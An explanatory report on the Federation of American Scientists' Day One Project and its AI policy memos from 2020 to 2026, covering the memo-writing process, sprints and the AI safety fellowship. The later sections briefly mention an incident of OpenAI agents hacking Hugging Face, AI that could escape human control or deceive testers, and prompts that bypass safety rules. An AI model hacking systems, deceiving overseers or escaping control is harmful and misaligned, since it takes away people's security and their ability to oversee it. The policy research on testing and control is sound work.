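# The Day One Project of the Federation of American Scientists and its AI policy memos

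## What is the Day One Project, and how does it turn an idea into a policy memo?

The Day One Project is a program of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, DC. Its staff help scientists, engineers and other people outside government write short policy proposals, most of them for federal officials, and FAS publishes them on its website as Day One memos. A memo describes a problem and the opportunity to address it, then lays out a plan of action for a named decision-maker such as Congress or a federal agency. Subjects have ranged from extreme heat and housing to artificial intelligence (AI). By early 2025, FAS counted more than 200 ideas and more than 300 contributors, according to *Democratizing the policymaking process*, the project's web page at the time.

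The name refers to the first day of a presidential term. The founders wanted a stock of finished proposals ready by then, whoever won the election.

### FAS and the case for presidential transitions

Atomic researchers founded the organization in 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. They soon changed "Atomic" to "American" because hundreds of scientists from other disciplines had joined, according to an FAS job notice, *Chief Science Officer*. FAS continued to work on nuclear weapons and government secrecy into the 2020s. The Day One Project, timed to the electoral calendar, took it into a much wider range of subjects.

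A new American president has to fill the top posts in every agency and settle on priorities in a matter of weeks. Many of the new officials have had little time to work out detailed plans, so an outsider with a finished proposal is more likely to be heard then than in the middle of a term. Daniel Correa, the project's founder, called this a "policy window" in a March 2024 essay for FAS, and thought it would open for a second-term president too. Correa recalls that the original pitch was 100 science and technology ideas for whoever took office in January 2021. Since nobody knew who that would be, the team looked for ideas that could draw support from both parties.

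The Union of Concerned Scientists also prepared for the next presidential term, publishing its own blueprint six days after the Day One launch. *Presidential Recommendations for 2020* (Carter, MacKinney and colleagues, 2020) attacked the Trump administration's record on science and asked the next president to repair it, which made it poorly suited to a second Trump term. Correa's team wanted its proposals to be usable whether or not Trump won.

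### Founding and launch

The project began inside FAS. Correa joined the organization in 2019 to launch it, according to a 2021 press release, *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*, and his biography on the Institute for Progress' *Dan Correa* page. Early coverage can suggest otherwise, because the project had its own website and some of its supporters described it publicly without mentioning FAS. By late 2020, though, a notice from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, *Day One Project Seeks Input on Top 100 Science Roles in Government*, identified it as an FAS initiative.

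Correa worked under President Obama at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Correa then led a forerunner of the Day One Project, Stanford University's Technology and Public Policy Project, which also enlisted technical and policy experts to write proposals for officials. At FAS, Correa added an election deadline and invited people with no background in policy to take part.

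The Day One Project launched on January 23, 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint. The launch was held at a conference at the National Academy of Sciences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Policy Update for January February 2020* (2020), a newsletter from one of the co-sponsors, mentions a conversation between Tom Kalil and the economist Tyler Cowen, and another with Kumar Garg, who later joined the FAS board.

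Luminary Labs' *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality* (2020) reports that the organizers had posted 15 starter ideas and asked their audience for more by February 6. Contributors used an online form to explain what the problem was, why it mattered, and what they would do about it. A selected group would then spend 45 days turning rough ideas into proposals with the help of veteran policy experts, and pitch the proposals to policymakers later in the year. People at the event discussed antimicrobial resistance, climate change, 5G networks and the manufacturing workforce.

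A leadership council gave the project credibility with both parties. Its co-chairs were John Holdren, who had been Obama's science adviser and director of OSTP, and Susan Eisenhower, a consultant who had sat on an Energy Department advisory board under George W. Bush. In *The Next Administration Must Get Science and Technology Policy Right* (2020), a September op-ed in Scientific American, they and seven others argued that whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden won, federal science institutions needed rebuilding and the work required expertise from the first day of the term. The problems they listed included the pandemic, wildfires and national security, but not AI.

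The nine signatories came from both parties, but six had held posts or advisory seats under Obama. The Republican side consisted of Eisenhower; Deborah Wince-Smith, who had served under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush; and the former Pennsylvania congressman Ryan Costello.

Philanthropies paid for the work. FAS's *About the Day One Project*, a copy of the project's web page as of June 2021, lists eight partners: Craig Newmark Philanthropies; the Kavli, Kauffman, Moore, Lemelson and Ford foundations; a Chan Zuckerberg foundation; and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. InfluenceWatch counts more than 20 funders. The two figures may cover different periods, or the page may list only the larger donors.

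Memos were one part of the preparation for 2021. Over about a year, the staff also held workshops with more than 250 veteran policymakers, covering almost every major federal agency with a large science mission. They kept the discussions off the record to get candid accounts of what had gone wrong before. In late 2020 they asked scientists to name the 100 most important science and technology jobs in government, and the answers produced a list of 150. Filling such jobs was a side activity, although InfluenceWatch describes it as the purpose of the whole project. The interest in staffing led in 2021 to the Talent Hub, which places outside experts in temporary federal posts.

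On January 15, 2021, President-elect Biden wrote to Eric Lander, his science adviser, asking how the country could best use science and technology and adding five narrower questions. About six weeks later, the project answered with a set of its existing proposals, according to FAS's *Science in the Public Interest*. Biden had asked what policy lessons the pandemic held, and the project offered a 2020 memo proposing a health research agency modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The submission also included a plan for open-source drug development.

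This was the policy window Correa had imagined, except that Lander had signed the project's op-ed four months before Biden's letter. The people behind the project were insiders, though its memo writers may have been outsiders.

### How the project changed FAS

Ali Nouri, the president of FAS, left in January 2021 to join the Biden administration. Correa became acting president, then chief executive later that year. Joshua Schoop, the Day One Project's deputy director, was promoted to director. FAS announced his promotion on a press page titled *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress*, where it also introduced a director of science policy and its first director for education, workforce and talent.

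FAS then created the roles of head of fellowship programs, chief financial officer and chief growth officer. *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team* introduces the three hires and attributes the organization's "rapid growth" to rising philanthropic support. FAS also took on fiscal sponsorship, which lets small science groups raise money through an established charity. In January 2025 it appointed the astrophysicist Jedidah Isler as its first chief science officer (FAS, 2025).

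FAS's funding grew along with its staff. InfluenceWatch reports that FAS had $6.76 million in revenue and $2.87 million in expenses in 2020. In a job notice for a combined finance and operations chief, FAS described itself as scaling up to about $30 million a year, more than four times its 2020 revenue. That was a target, and actual revenue may have been lower.

Correa's official biography, FAS's *Daniel Correa*, credits him with widening the portfolio from nuclear transparency to "all of science policymaking". In 2025 the FAS website's menus still listed nuclear weapons among its main issues. By October 2026 the main issues were climate and environment, emerging technology, global risk, government capacity, and state and local innovation, and the Nuclear Information Project had moved to a separate list of initiatives. The Day One Project began as a side venture but supplied FAS with its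 chief executive and much of its way of working. In October 2026 Isler referred to the whole organization's model as "our policy entrepreneurship model".

Correa was still chief executive in late 2026. Gilman Louie, a technology investor who has chaired the board since 2009, will step down at the end of the year. FAS has elected Kumar Garg, who spoke at the 2020 launch, as interim chair from January 2027. Garg runs Renaissance Philanthropy and was previously an executive at Schmidt Futures. FAS (2026) announced in March that Matt Lira, a Republican with White House experience who also advised the House leaders Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy, had joined the board.

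### From submission to memo

FAS teaches what it calls policy entrepreneurship, in which an expert develops a policy idea and then works with officials to get it adopted. Correa values persistence as much as the idea. In the 2024 essay, he praises contributors who were willing to work a proposal into usable form, talk to policymakers and keep pushing for it after publication. A memo is the first product of this work, and the method described below mostly covers how to produce one.

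An author with an idea but no program to join goes through the Open Call, which accepts submissions all year. The early 2025 rules asked for a description of no more than 350 words, plus a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. FAS's *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, the version of the page from November 2026, asks for "a concise summary" in place of the word limit, and is more exact about the contents. The author has to supply:

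- the idea itself, with any research or data that supports it
- the problem in society that it addresses
- the reason the matter is urgent now
- the "customer", and the specific steps that customer would take
- what becomes possible if the plan succeeds

The questions about the problem and the idea date back to the January 2020 form. The question about the customer was added later and is more demanding. FAS uses "customer" to mean the official or body with the power to carry out the plan, and an author who cannot name one probably has an opinion but not yet a proposal. Similarly, according to the current page, a memo should equip a decision-maker to act, "not merely to identify a problem or raise situational awareness".

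Staff then decide which ideas to take on. In spring 2024 they reviewed submissions every week, according to the Day One Project's *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb*. By early 2025 the reviews were "bi-weekly," and they are now monthly. FAS does not explain why reviews became less frequent or publish how many submissions it turns down.

Once staff accept an idea, the author and the FAS team edit the memo together, mainly in writing. In early 2025, FAS told authors to expect 10 to 15 hours of work over a couple of months. It now estimates a few hours a week for 4 to 12 weeks, depending on the program, sometimes with required training sessions. At three hours a week, that is 12 to 36 hours.

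FAS publishes finished memos on its site, but only from people who have gone through one of its memo-writing programs. Publication is not an endorsement. An early memo carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the project or its leadership council.

As the last step, FAS promised on its early 2025 page to connect authors with "relevant idea customers who can help drive implementation". The current page lists resources, training, feedback and coaching. Staff may well still make introductions, but FAS no longer advertises them there in the same terms.

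For example, Schoop, Prabhakar and colleagues (March 2021) begin their memo, *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor*, with the difficulties facing American workers. They name their intended readers, Congress and the Biden-Harris administration, in the opening sentence. They ask for $100 million a year for five years to set up a research agency for labor, a request specific enough for a congressional aide to use in a budget discussion.

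The list of authors includes Schoop, then the project's deputy director; Andrew Sosanya, its policy analyst; and Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA who had signed the 2020 op-ed. FAS describes its aim as democratizing policymaking, and many contributors were newcomers. But its own staff and well-connected veterans have also written memos, and a count of memos does not separate theirs from the rest.

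Published memos also run longer than the format allows. In early 2025, FAS defined a Day One memo as two to three pages and under 1,000 words. The same page listed its four latest memos with estimated reading times of 12, 12, 6 and 10 minutes. At an ordinary pace of 200 to 250 words a minute, the shortest has at least 1,200 words and the longest two have between 2,400 and 3,000. The estimates may include notes and other extra material, so the core argument could be closer to the limit, but all four memos seem to exceed it. On the current page, FAS asks only that memos be concise.

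### Accelerators, sprints and the route for AI ideas

Many authors have developed their memos in accelerators, training programs in which a group works on a common subject for several weeks. The first, in 2020, lasted 45 days. By 2021, accelerators usually lasted nine weeks.

The Technology Policy Accelerator, which began in March 2021, is the best-documented early case. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Day One Project* (2022), a directory entry, describes a plan for participants to work with policy advisers, meet veteran policymakers to learn how policies are carried out, and practice writing recommendations that Congress or the administration could use. More than 30 authors took part and produced 18 proposals. The program closed with a showcase where Quentin Palfrey, then acting general counsel of the Commerce Department, and Cori Zarek, a former deputy chief technology officer, commented on federal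 technology policy.

The showcase featured five of the 18 proposals, which dealt with a national quantum workforce, the harms of digital surveillance, accessibility standards for fully autonomous vehicles, clearer information about careers in technology, and a shared computing resource for research on disinformation. Participants left with a written proposal and some exposure to people who had held the relevant jobs. For a university researcher, that contact may have been harder to get than the editing.

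FAS relied on partners to recruit for other accelerators. It ran one on "progress studies" with the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose board includes Correa, and another for early-career researchers with the National Science Policy Network. In its application form, the Day One Project promised help with "generating a policy idea and translating it into impact".

Participants' comments on the FAS site are positive, but FAS selected them. One participant reported starting the nine-week program with "literally" no knowledge of policymaking. A graduate student in public policy said the program condensed some of the main lessons of a year of study. Both comments are about what participants learned, which is easier for them to judge than whether a memo will change anything.

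In March 2024, as FAS prepared to repeat the exercise for the next election as Day One 2025, Correa reported that there had been 18 accelerators with 183 participants since the first batch of memos, and that these had led to 132 further memos and recommendations. That is about ten people and seven documents per accelerator, so the 2021 technology program was roughly two and a half to three times the average size. These are FAS's own counts, and "recommendations" may include items shorter than a full memo.

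Besides accelerators, FAS runs sprints, which are calls for memos on one theme within a fixed period. Sprints suit subjects on which Congress or an agency is about to act. In spring 2024, the project invited ideas for AI legislation on its web page by March 29, separately from the general form. For the election, FAS's *Day One 2025* (2024) set five priority areas, one more than Correa had announced in March.

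By late 2026 FAS had narrowed the Open Call to give priority to ideas about the research system: faster and more experimental ways of funding science, the quality and integrity of research, the supply of researchers (including those from abroad), new forms of research finance, and the measurable benefit of research to the public. The same page displayed proposals for Colorado on data centers, farming and a shortage of physicians, so the method is no longer used only for federal policy.

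None of the Open Call's priorities concerns AI, though FAS has not excluded AI proposals. FAS does not publish figures on how each memo began, but its recent AI work has come largely through themed programs. The November 2026 page highlights ten memos from an AI Trust and Fairness Sprint. FAS also runs an AI safety fellowship, whose latest round drew 3,700 applicants, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

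## What did its AI memos propose between 2020 and the start of the 2025 administration?

FAS published AI memos in three main rounds: for the 2020 election and the months after it, for Congress in mid-2024, and for the 2024 election. AI was a minor subject at first, but by the winter of 2024–25 more than a third of new memos dealt with it. Most authors wanted the government to fund AI research, help schools and agencies use AI, or stop harms that people had already reported. Few wrote about catastrophic risk, the possibility of AI contributing to deaths or disruption on a very large scale.

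### The 2020–21 transition memos and technology accelerator

First-round authors wrote for "the next administration" and, once Biden had won, for the Biden-Harris administration. The accelerator added 18 proposals. The share on AI was probably small, but it is uncertain because in June 2021 FAS gave no total for the transition series. Of 24 memos from the period that FAS reproduces on its website, none is mainly about AI. They cover the pandemic, broadband, climate, schools and the commercialization of research. The closest is a proposal for a Future of Work Commission, which would have looked for a new model of work as technology disrupted employment. Schoop and colleagues also gave automation as one reason to create a research agency for labor.

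At least four other memos dealt with AI directly, three of them about building more of it. *Advancing American AI through National Public-Private Partnerships for AI Research* (Kurose and Crawford, 2020) asked for ten national AI institutes, each lasting ten years. Industry and federal research agencies would jointly give each institute $10 million a year, for a total of $1 billion across all ten over the decade. *A National Program for Building Artificial Intelligence within Communities* (Delgado, 2020) began with competition with China and argued that funding fundamental and defense research would not be enough to keep the American lead. *A National AI for Good Initiative* (Mitchell, Sun and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers working on major social and scientific problems often had too little high-quality public data to use AI.

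The fourth memo, *Addressing Challenges at the Intersection of Civil Rights and Technology* (2020), was about discrimination. Laura Moy, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Gabrielle Rejouis, a senior policy manager at the advocacy group Color Of Change, argued that civil rights agencies lacked technical staff, while agencies that understood technology knew too little about civil rights law. For example, the housing department charged Facebook with discriminatory advertising only after outside advocates had documented the problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had never issued a complaint over bias in an algorithm.

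Moy and Rejouis wanted a task force in OSTP, led by the US chief technology officer. It would lend staff from one agency to another, get technologists into civil rights offices, and press agencies to explain how anti-discrimination law applied to automated advertising. They gave no cost estimate. An administration could have done most of this without Congress, which may be why task forces were so popular in the series. Other authors asked for White House task forces on digital privacy, infectious disease and, in a memo that FAS also reproduces, competition in digital markets.

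FAS's *Technology Policy Accelerator* (2022) lists nine subjects, including disinformation, broadband, quantum information science and autonomous vehicles. AI was not a separate subject, but two of the five proposals in the closing showcase involved it. The accelerator's proposals could address either Congress or the administration.

Stephen Caines, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics who also advised San Jose on technology policy, wrote one of the memos. *Mitigating and Preventing the Existing Harms of Digital Surveillance Technology* (Caines 2021) dealt with facial recognition, license plate readers and predictive policing, which uses software to identify people or places that might be involved in crime. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office applied a predictive system to juveniles. Police made 21 visits in five months to one 15-year-old accused of stealing bicycles.

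Caines proposed an executive order requiring vendors and agencies to report federally funded surveillance contracts to the Justice Department and keep records of how the technology performed. The FTC would get $10 million over two years to study the market and write rules for it. Each of the ten most populous cities would get $5 million for a privacy office or oversight board. Any agency that wanted federal money for surveillance would first have to assess the effects on privacy and on racial and ethnic groups, and the Justice Department could veto the deployment.

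The order's legal basis was the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch, and the rules relied on the FTC's existing powers. Caines noted that the commission could still seek injunctions, although the Supreme Court had just restricted its ability to recover money for consumers. Caines left out data brokers, private camera networks such as Ring, and outright bans on the most dangerous uses.

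Caines justified federal involvement in local policing by saying that police departments had ignored state and local privacy rules. FAS's *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* argues from scale: some cities already require their police to seek approval for new surveillance tools, but the country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

The other showcase proposal was about who could ride in a self-driving car. Paul Fink was a doctoral researcher at the University of Maine, where Nicholas Giudice was a professor who studied how blind people get information and find their way. Fink and Giudice (2021) found in *Federal Accessibility Standards for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* that nine states and the District of Columbia required an ordinary driver's license even in a fully autonomous vehicle. Such laws would exclude many of the people who had the most to gain from the technology.

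They asked the Transportation Department and its highway safety agency to write accessibility standards under their existing powers. Vehicles would have to give information by sight, sound and touch, and connect to a passenger's phone. The standards would draw on disability law, on federal guidance from 2016 that the first Trump administration had replaced, and on new research, including a department program that supported Fink's own work. They did not estimate the cost.

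The memo also proposed a national operator's license without the usual vision and movement tests. This was the weaker part of the plan, because states decide who may drive. The memo cited the REAL ID program as a precedent, but that program regulates the information identity cards must carry.

These proposals treated AI as a research field to fund or as a new source of familiar problems in policing, housing and transport. None was about catastrophic risk. FAS (2023) returned to some of the same problems in an accelerator on racial equity in technology policy, run with the Kapor Center.

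### The AI Legislation Policy Sprint of 2024

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Congress held many hearings on AI but had passed none of the main proposals by early 2024. FAS decided to gather proposals for legislation. Its invitation, *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, asked for pragmatic, bipartisan ideas and told applicants to write for Congress, whereas earlier authors had mostly written for agencies. Participants would work three to four hours a week and receive $1,500 for each accepted proposal. FAS planned to begin in mid-April and published the results between June 24 and 28.

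FAS's *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) sorts the 15 AI memos into four groups.

| Theme | Memos | What Congress would do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | 4 | Create a NIST foundation; protect independent AI researchers; offer visas to founders of national security AI companies; open shared classified workspaces for defense contractors |
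| Trust and safety | 3 | Set up an AI incident reporting hub; fund an early warning system for AI-powered threats; protect children's voice recordings |
| Education | 6 | Train teachers; train students; create a national center; help states plan; speed up research on generative AI; protect students with disabilities from harmful monitoring |
| Health care | 2 | Set data-sharing standards; reduce bias in clinical AI |

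The large number of education memos may reflect what FAS asked for as much as the writers' priorities. In its invitation, FAS had put education first among the subjects it wanted and named teachers and school administrators among its ideal applicants. The memo on classified workspaces is only loosely about AI, and the one-line summary from FAS does not mention AI.

Several authors already worked in policy, including David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who co-wrote the incident reporting memo. ARI's proposed reporting hub would be voluntary and would borrow from existing cybersecurity schemes. Robusto reported in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (2024) that FAS had received proposals from academia, think tanks, industry and civil society. Satwik Dutta wrote about companies that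 store children's voice recordings and profit from them without parental consent, and he summarized the problem in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (2024).

Only the early warning memo was mainly about severe threats. It proposed an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The office would receive and sort reports about AI capabilities with both civilian and dangerous uses, then pass them to other parts of government. The proposed incident hub and protection for independent researchers might also reveal such threats, though both would cover ordinary failures too. Even counting those two memos, only three of the 15 addressed severe threats, half as many as addressed education.

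### The NIST foundation memo

FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* addressed a funding shortfall at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and had more work than it could pay for. In October 2023 President Biden gave NIST new responsibilities for AI, and it set up an AI Safety Institute as part of its response. Alex Srdanovic, who worked at FAS, wrote the memo, according to a colleague's article in Tech Policy Press, *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*.

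Srdanovic put NIST's budget at roughly $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year and noted that Congress had given the agency less than it requested since fiscal year 2022. According to the Tech Policy Press article, earmarks, money Congress reserves for particular projects, reduced funding for NIST's core programs by almost $100 million in 2024. The agency also struggled to match private-sector pay. Srdanovic thought NIST's purchasing rules also slowed innovation, but the evidence was an inspector general's report from 2005.

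The proposed solution was a charity with its own board, which Congress would authorize to raise private money for NIST's work. It could fund fellowships with pay that competed with AI company salaries, evaluate new AI systems quickly, and run large prize competitions for better tests of what AI can do. Srdanovic took these examples from a June 2024 paper by the Institute for Progress (IFP). In its own report on the idea, IFP argued that a foundation should add to congressional funding, not replace it.

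Under the plan, NIST could not create such a body by itself, so Congress would have to. Srdanovic's main legal model was the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One law lets the health secretary accept gifts, and another sets up the foundation's governance and lets the CDC director accept its money and services. The foundation has raised $2.2 billion for 1,400 programs since 1995. Srdanovic did not identify an equivalent law on gifts to NIST, so congressional staff would have had to find one or write it into the bill.

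Congress authorized a more recent model, a foundation for the Energy Department, in 2022, but the foundation had no board until May 2024. A NIST foundation on the same schedule would have been little help with the deadlines in Biden's order, although it might have been useful for later work.

Srdanovic gave no start-up cost or fundraising target. The case for private money was based on about $1.5 billion that large donors had already given to AI work and another $200 million that ten philanthropies had promised in 2023. It is unclear how much of this NIST could have attracted.

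Srdanovic raised the most serious objection to the plan, which was conflicts of interest. The National Football League had allegedly tried to influence who received money for a brain injury study it was funding through a similar foundation, and Coca-Cola had given the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. Srdanovic therefore proposed barring anonymous gifts, requiring donors to disclose their interests, and keeping them out of project decisions. But the plan counted corporate donations as a measure of success and had no rule against gifts from AI developers, so a company could have helped pay for the office that tested its models.

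### Day One 2025

In August 2024, FAS opened the collection for the next election, again intended for whoever took office. The collection's five priority areas probably match the labels on the memos: emerging technology, government capacity, environment, education and workforce, and global risk.

The size of this round is hard to determine. FAS gave a total of more than 200 ideas in early 2025, but that may cover the project's whole library. FAS also included the 15 sprint memos and memos on extreme heat from that April in the Day One 2025 collection, so adding up the rounds would count some memos twice.

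The 30 memos that FAS published between December 17, 2024, and March 13, 2025, give a better measure of the share on AI. Judging by titles and summaries, 11 of them, or about 37 percent, concern AI. Several are about the government's own use of it. One memo proposed AI specialists in each of the health department's ten agencies, and another proposed a federal center to help states and cities buy AI. A third proposed that agencies require grant recipients to follow trustworthy AI practices and enforce that requirement.

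Other memos dealt with children's safety, competition law, and fake images and text. Those on fakes proposed research into ways to authenticate digital content and a NIST framework for tracing AI-generated text to its source. A memo on data sharing warned that removing names from a dataset no longer protects privacy in an era of big data and AI. Others proposed life science datasets suited to AI and a clearinghouse to help train teachers.

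Judging by their summaries, none of the 11 memos is mainly about catastrophic risk. The sprint six months earlier had covered dangerous capabilities more, so interest in the subject did not grow steadily with the number of AI memos.

FAS proposed some ideas more than once. In December 2020, it published a proposal for participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public discuss a technology before officials decide what to do about it. In January 2025, it published another, asking the next administration to set up a unit for these assessments.

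### The AI acquisition memo

FAS published *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* on January 8, 2025, 12 days before the inauguration. The author described federal buyers who had too many instructions and no clear order in which to follow them. The White House budget office had issued guidance on using AI and, in October 2024, on buying it. Buyers also had to follow executive orders, their own agencies' policies, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases. Agency staff and vendors told the author they did not know when in the purchasing process to assess an AI system's risks, though the author does not report how many said this.

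The memo proposed an American version of a Brazilian government website for buying innovative products. The Brazilian site is laid out like a subway map. A buyer answers a questionnaire and gets a recommended "line", or purchasing method. Each stop is a stage of the purchase, with the relevant rules, risk assessments and contract language. Brazil's federal audit court praised the site in 2023. The American version would cover only AI at first and might later expand to other innovative products.

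The work would begin with an inventory of existing rules and the gaps between them. Officials would then meet vendors, academics and civil society groups to write practical, non-binding advice. After that, they would build the site, keep it current and train federal staff to use it.

Responsibility for the site is less clear. The introduction assigns it to the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. In the detailed plan, the budget office's procurement policy staff lead the work with the General Services Administration, OSTP and a council of agency AI chiefs. A single owner would probably have made the site easier to run, since it would have to keep up with frequent changes.

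The author gave no cost and cited no specific statute. The author also did not ask Congress for new powers, because the site would only explain existing requirements. The General Services Administration had already published a guide to buying generative AI, which suggests it already had the authority to do this kind of work.

That made the proposal easier to start than a NIST foundation, but it also tied the site to the White House rules in force at the time. The author expected the incoming administration to issue new guidance and allowed for updates. By February 2025, FAS had added a notice to the memo warning of broken links because several government websites had gone offline.

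## What have its AI safety fellows and later AI programs proposed since 2025?

In 2025 FAS started a fellowship on AI safety, a subject few earlier Day One authors had written about. The first group published six memos that June. In 2026 FAS added ten memos on fairness and two proposals for independent testing of AI models. It also sent federal agencies letters and formal comments on AI under its own name.

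### The AI safety fellowship

The Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship is a part-time position for someone trying to get one policy idea adopted. FAS ran the first AI safety round with the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that trains technologists in policy work. *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, FAS's notice for that round, offered $5,000 for an average of five hours a week from January 13 to June 30, 2025. The total, about 120 hours, is several times what FAS asks of an ordinary memo author.

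Fellows had to complete at least three pieces of work, a progress report, and a portfolio recording their contacts and difficulties. FAS preferred people who had already written for the Day One Project or joined one of its accelerators, and people early in their careers with little policy experience. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) lists the six fellows as Maria Dooling, Kateryna Halstead, Jam Kraprayoon, Christopher Maximos, Joe O'Brien and Matteo Pistillo.

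The second round runs from September 30, 2026, to February 28, 2027, with the same stipend and hours. Its notice, also titled *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, doesn't mention Aspen or repeat the preference for earlier Day One authors, though it gives the project's email address for questions. FAS narrowed the subject to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It wanted applicants who understood a significant problem, had a concrete proposal with a credible route to adoption, and knew which institutions would have to carry it out. The fellow with the most specific and practical memo and advocacy plan may receive another $1,000.

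FAS announced its 2026 AI safety fellows on October 26, 2026, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It cited recent events as a reason for the program, including an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The fellows' subjects include testing frontier models for government use, protecting against biological threats, and training people to work on AI safety. FAS plans to launch their memos in Washington in late February 2027.

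### The six memos of June 2025

FAS published the first group's memos on June 10 and 11, 2025, all under the Day One label. The memos often presented safety as a condition for American leadership in AI, on the grounds that soldiers, companies and the public would not adopt systems they could not rely on. The most expensive proposal was to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute at NIST.

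| Subject | Who would act | Main proposal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National center | Congress and the Commerce Department | Expand CAISI to cover testing, emergencies and research | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| Interpretability | White House, Congress, research agencies and federal buyers | Fund research into how AI models work; prefer models people can explain | None given |
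| Assurance and security research | OSTP, the National Science Foundation and DARPA | Form a research consortium and a fellowship | About $40 million a year for the fellowship and its grants |
| Military benchmarking | Defense Department | Test models before purchase and throughout their use | $10 million on top of the testing budget |
| Nuclear command and control | Defense Department and the nuclear weapons agency | Write a common method for assessing AI risks | None given |
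| State and local grants | Congress and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Pay for ten pilot projects | $55 million over three years |

The assurance and security memo proposed a consortium for research that companies have little reason to fund. The author argued that companies fix failures that drive away customers but may neglect slower work on unexpected abilities in large models, protection against foreign governments, and the behavior of many AI agents acting together. Companies would supply models and computing credits, universities would supply researchers, and the government would pay for staff.

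The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also linked on its website to this memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, and to the one on the national center, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Some of the fellows may therefore have already had connections in AI policy, despite FAS's preference for newcomers.

The Defense Department already had a pilot project with the company Scale AI to develop tests for military AI. The benchmarking memo proposed that the department lead the testing itself, simulate particular missions, and measure how well people and AI worked together. In a DARPA air combat program, test pilots had often overridden the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The extra $10 million might not have paid for much testing. The memo warned that testing an advanced model could cost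 millions, and its example was GPT-3, which was by then five years old.

Congress had already declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. FAS's nuclear fellow argued that this was not enough, because people tend to defer to machines, even when the output is false but stated confidently. The fellow proposed that assessors test the AI systems with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, but did not propose keeping a system out of service if it failed.

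The state grants would follow the model of a federal cybersecurity program that had given states almost $1 billion. Each recipient would have to build a working system, such as AI for maintaining wastewater plants, and publish what it learned. The author answered the objection that 40 states would get nothing by saying that covering all 50 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that advice on AI might be out of date before the states had finished following it.

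### The national center

CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argued that this was far too little to deal with AI that could escape human control or help people make weapons. It proposed expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", which would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception. CAISI+ would also assess emergencies for the president and pay for research on keeping AI systems under control.

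The director would by law become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could submit assessments to the President's Daily Brief, issue threat warnings, and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's deputies or principals, who include cabinet secretaries. The author did not explain why a White House would agree to give so much authority to the head of an office inside NIST.

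The center would have much less power over AI companies and would start from CAISI's voluntary agreements with them. OSTP and the White House budget office would study existing emergency laws and report to Congress on any missing powers, such as those to subpoena records, obtain models for testing or oversee large computing facilities. The plan's main weakness is that, until Congress acted, a developer could refuse to share a model, which might leave the director with little to report despite having direct access to the president.

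Some tests require a copy of the model itself, which foreign governments might try to steal. The author therefore wanted a computing facility with no outside network connection, secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But no existing data center was secure enough, so the design would need new research. Under the author's schedule, construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the project and the center would be fully operational by early 2027, which left very little time to build it.

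Running the center at full cost throughout the proposed five-year authorization would cost about $490 million to $1.05 billion in total. Congress would fund it, with a NIST foundation as a possible backup. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review the center after three years.

IFP also argued in 2026 for strengthening CAISI. It pointed out that CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, even though the model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

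### The interpretability memo

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a particular answer. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warned that very capable AI could arrive before reliable interpretability methods. Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that such methods were five to ten years away, while some forecasters expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. In that case, the government might have to choose between using powerful systems it did not understand and falling behind.

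The author wrote that better methods might, for example, let engineers correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets it had memorized, or block prompts that get around its safety rules. Techniques for the first two already existed, but they often made the model worse at other tasks. Knowing where and how a model stores information might let engineers make smaller, safer changes.

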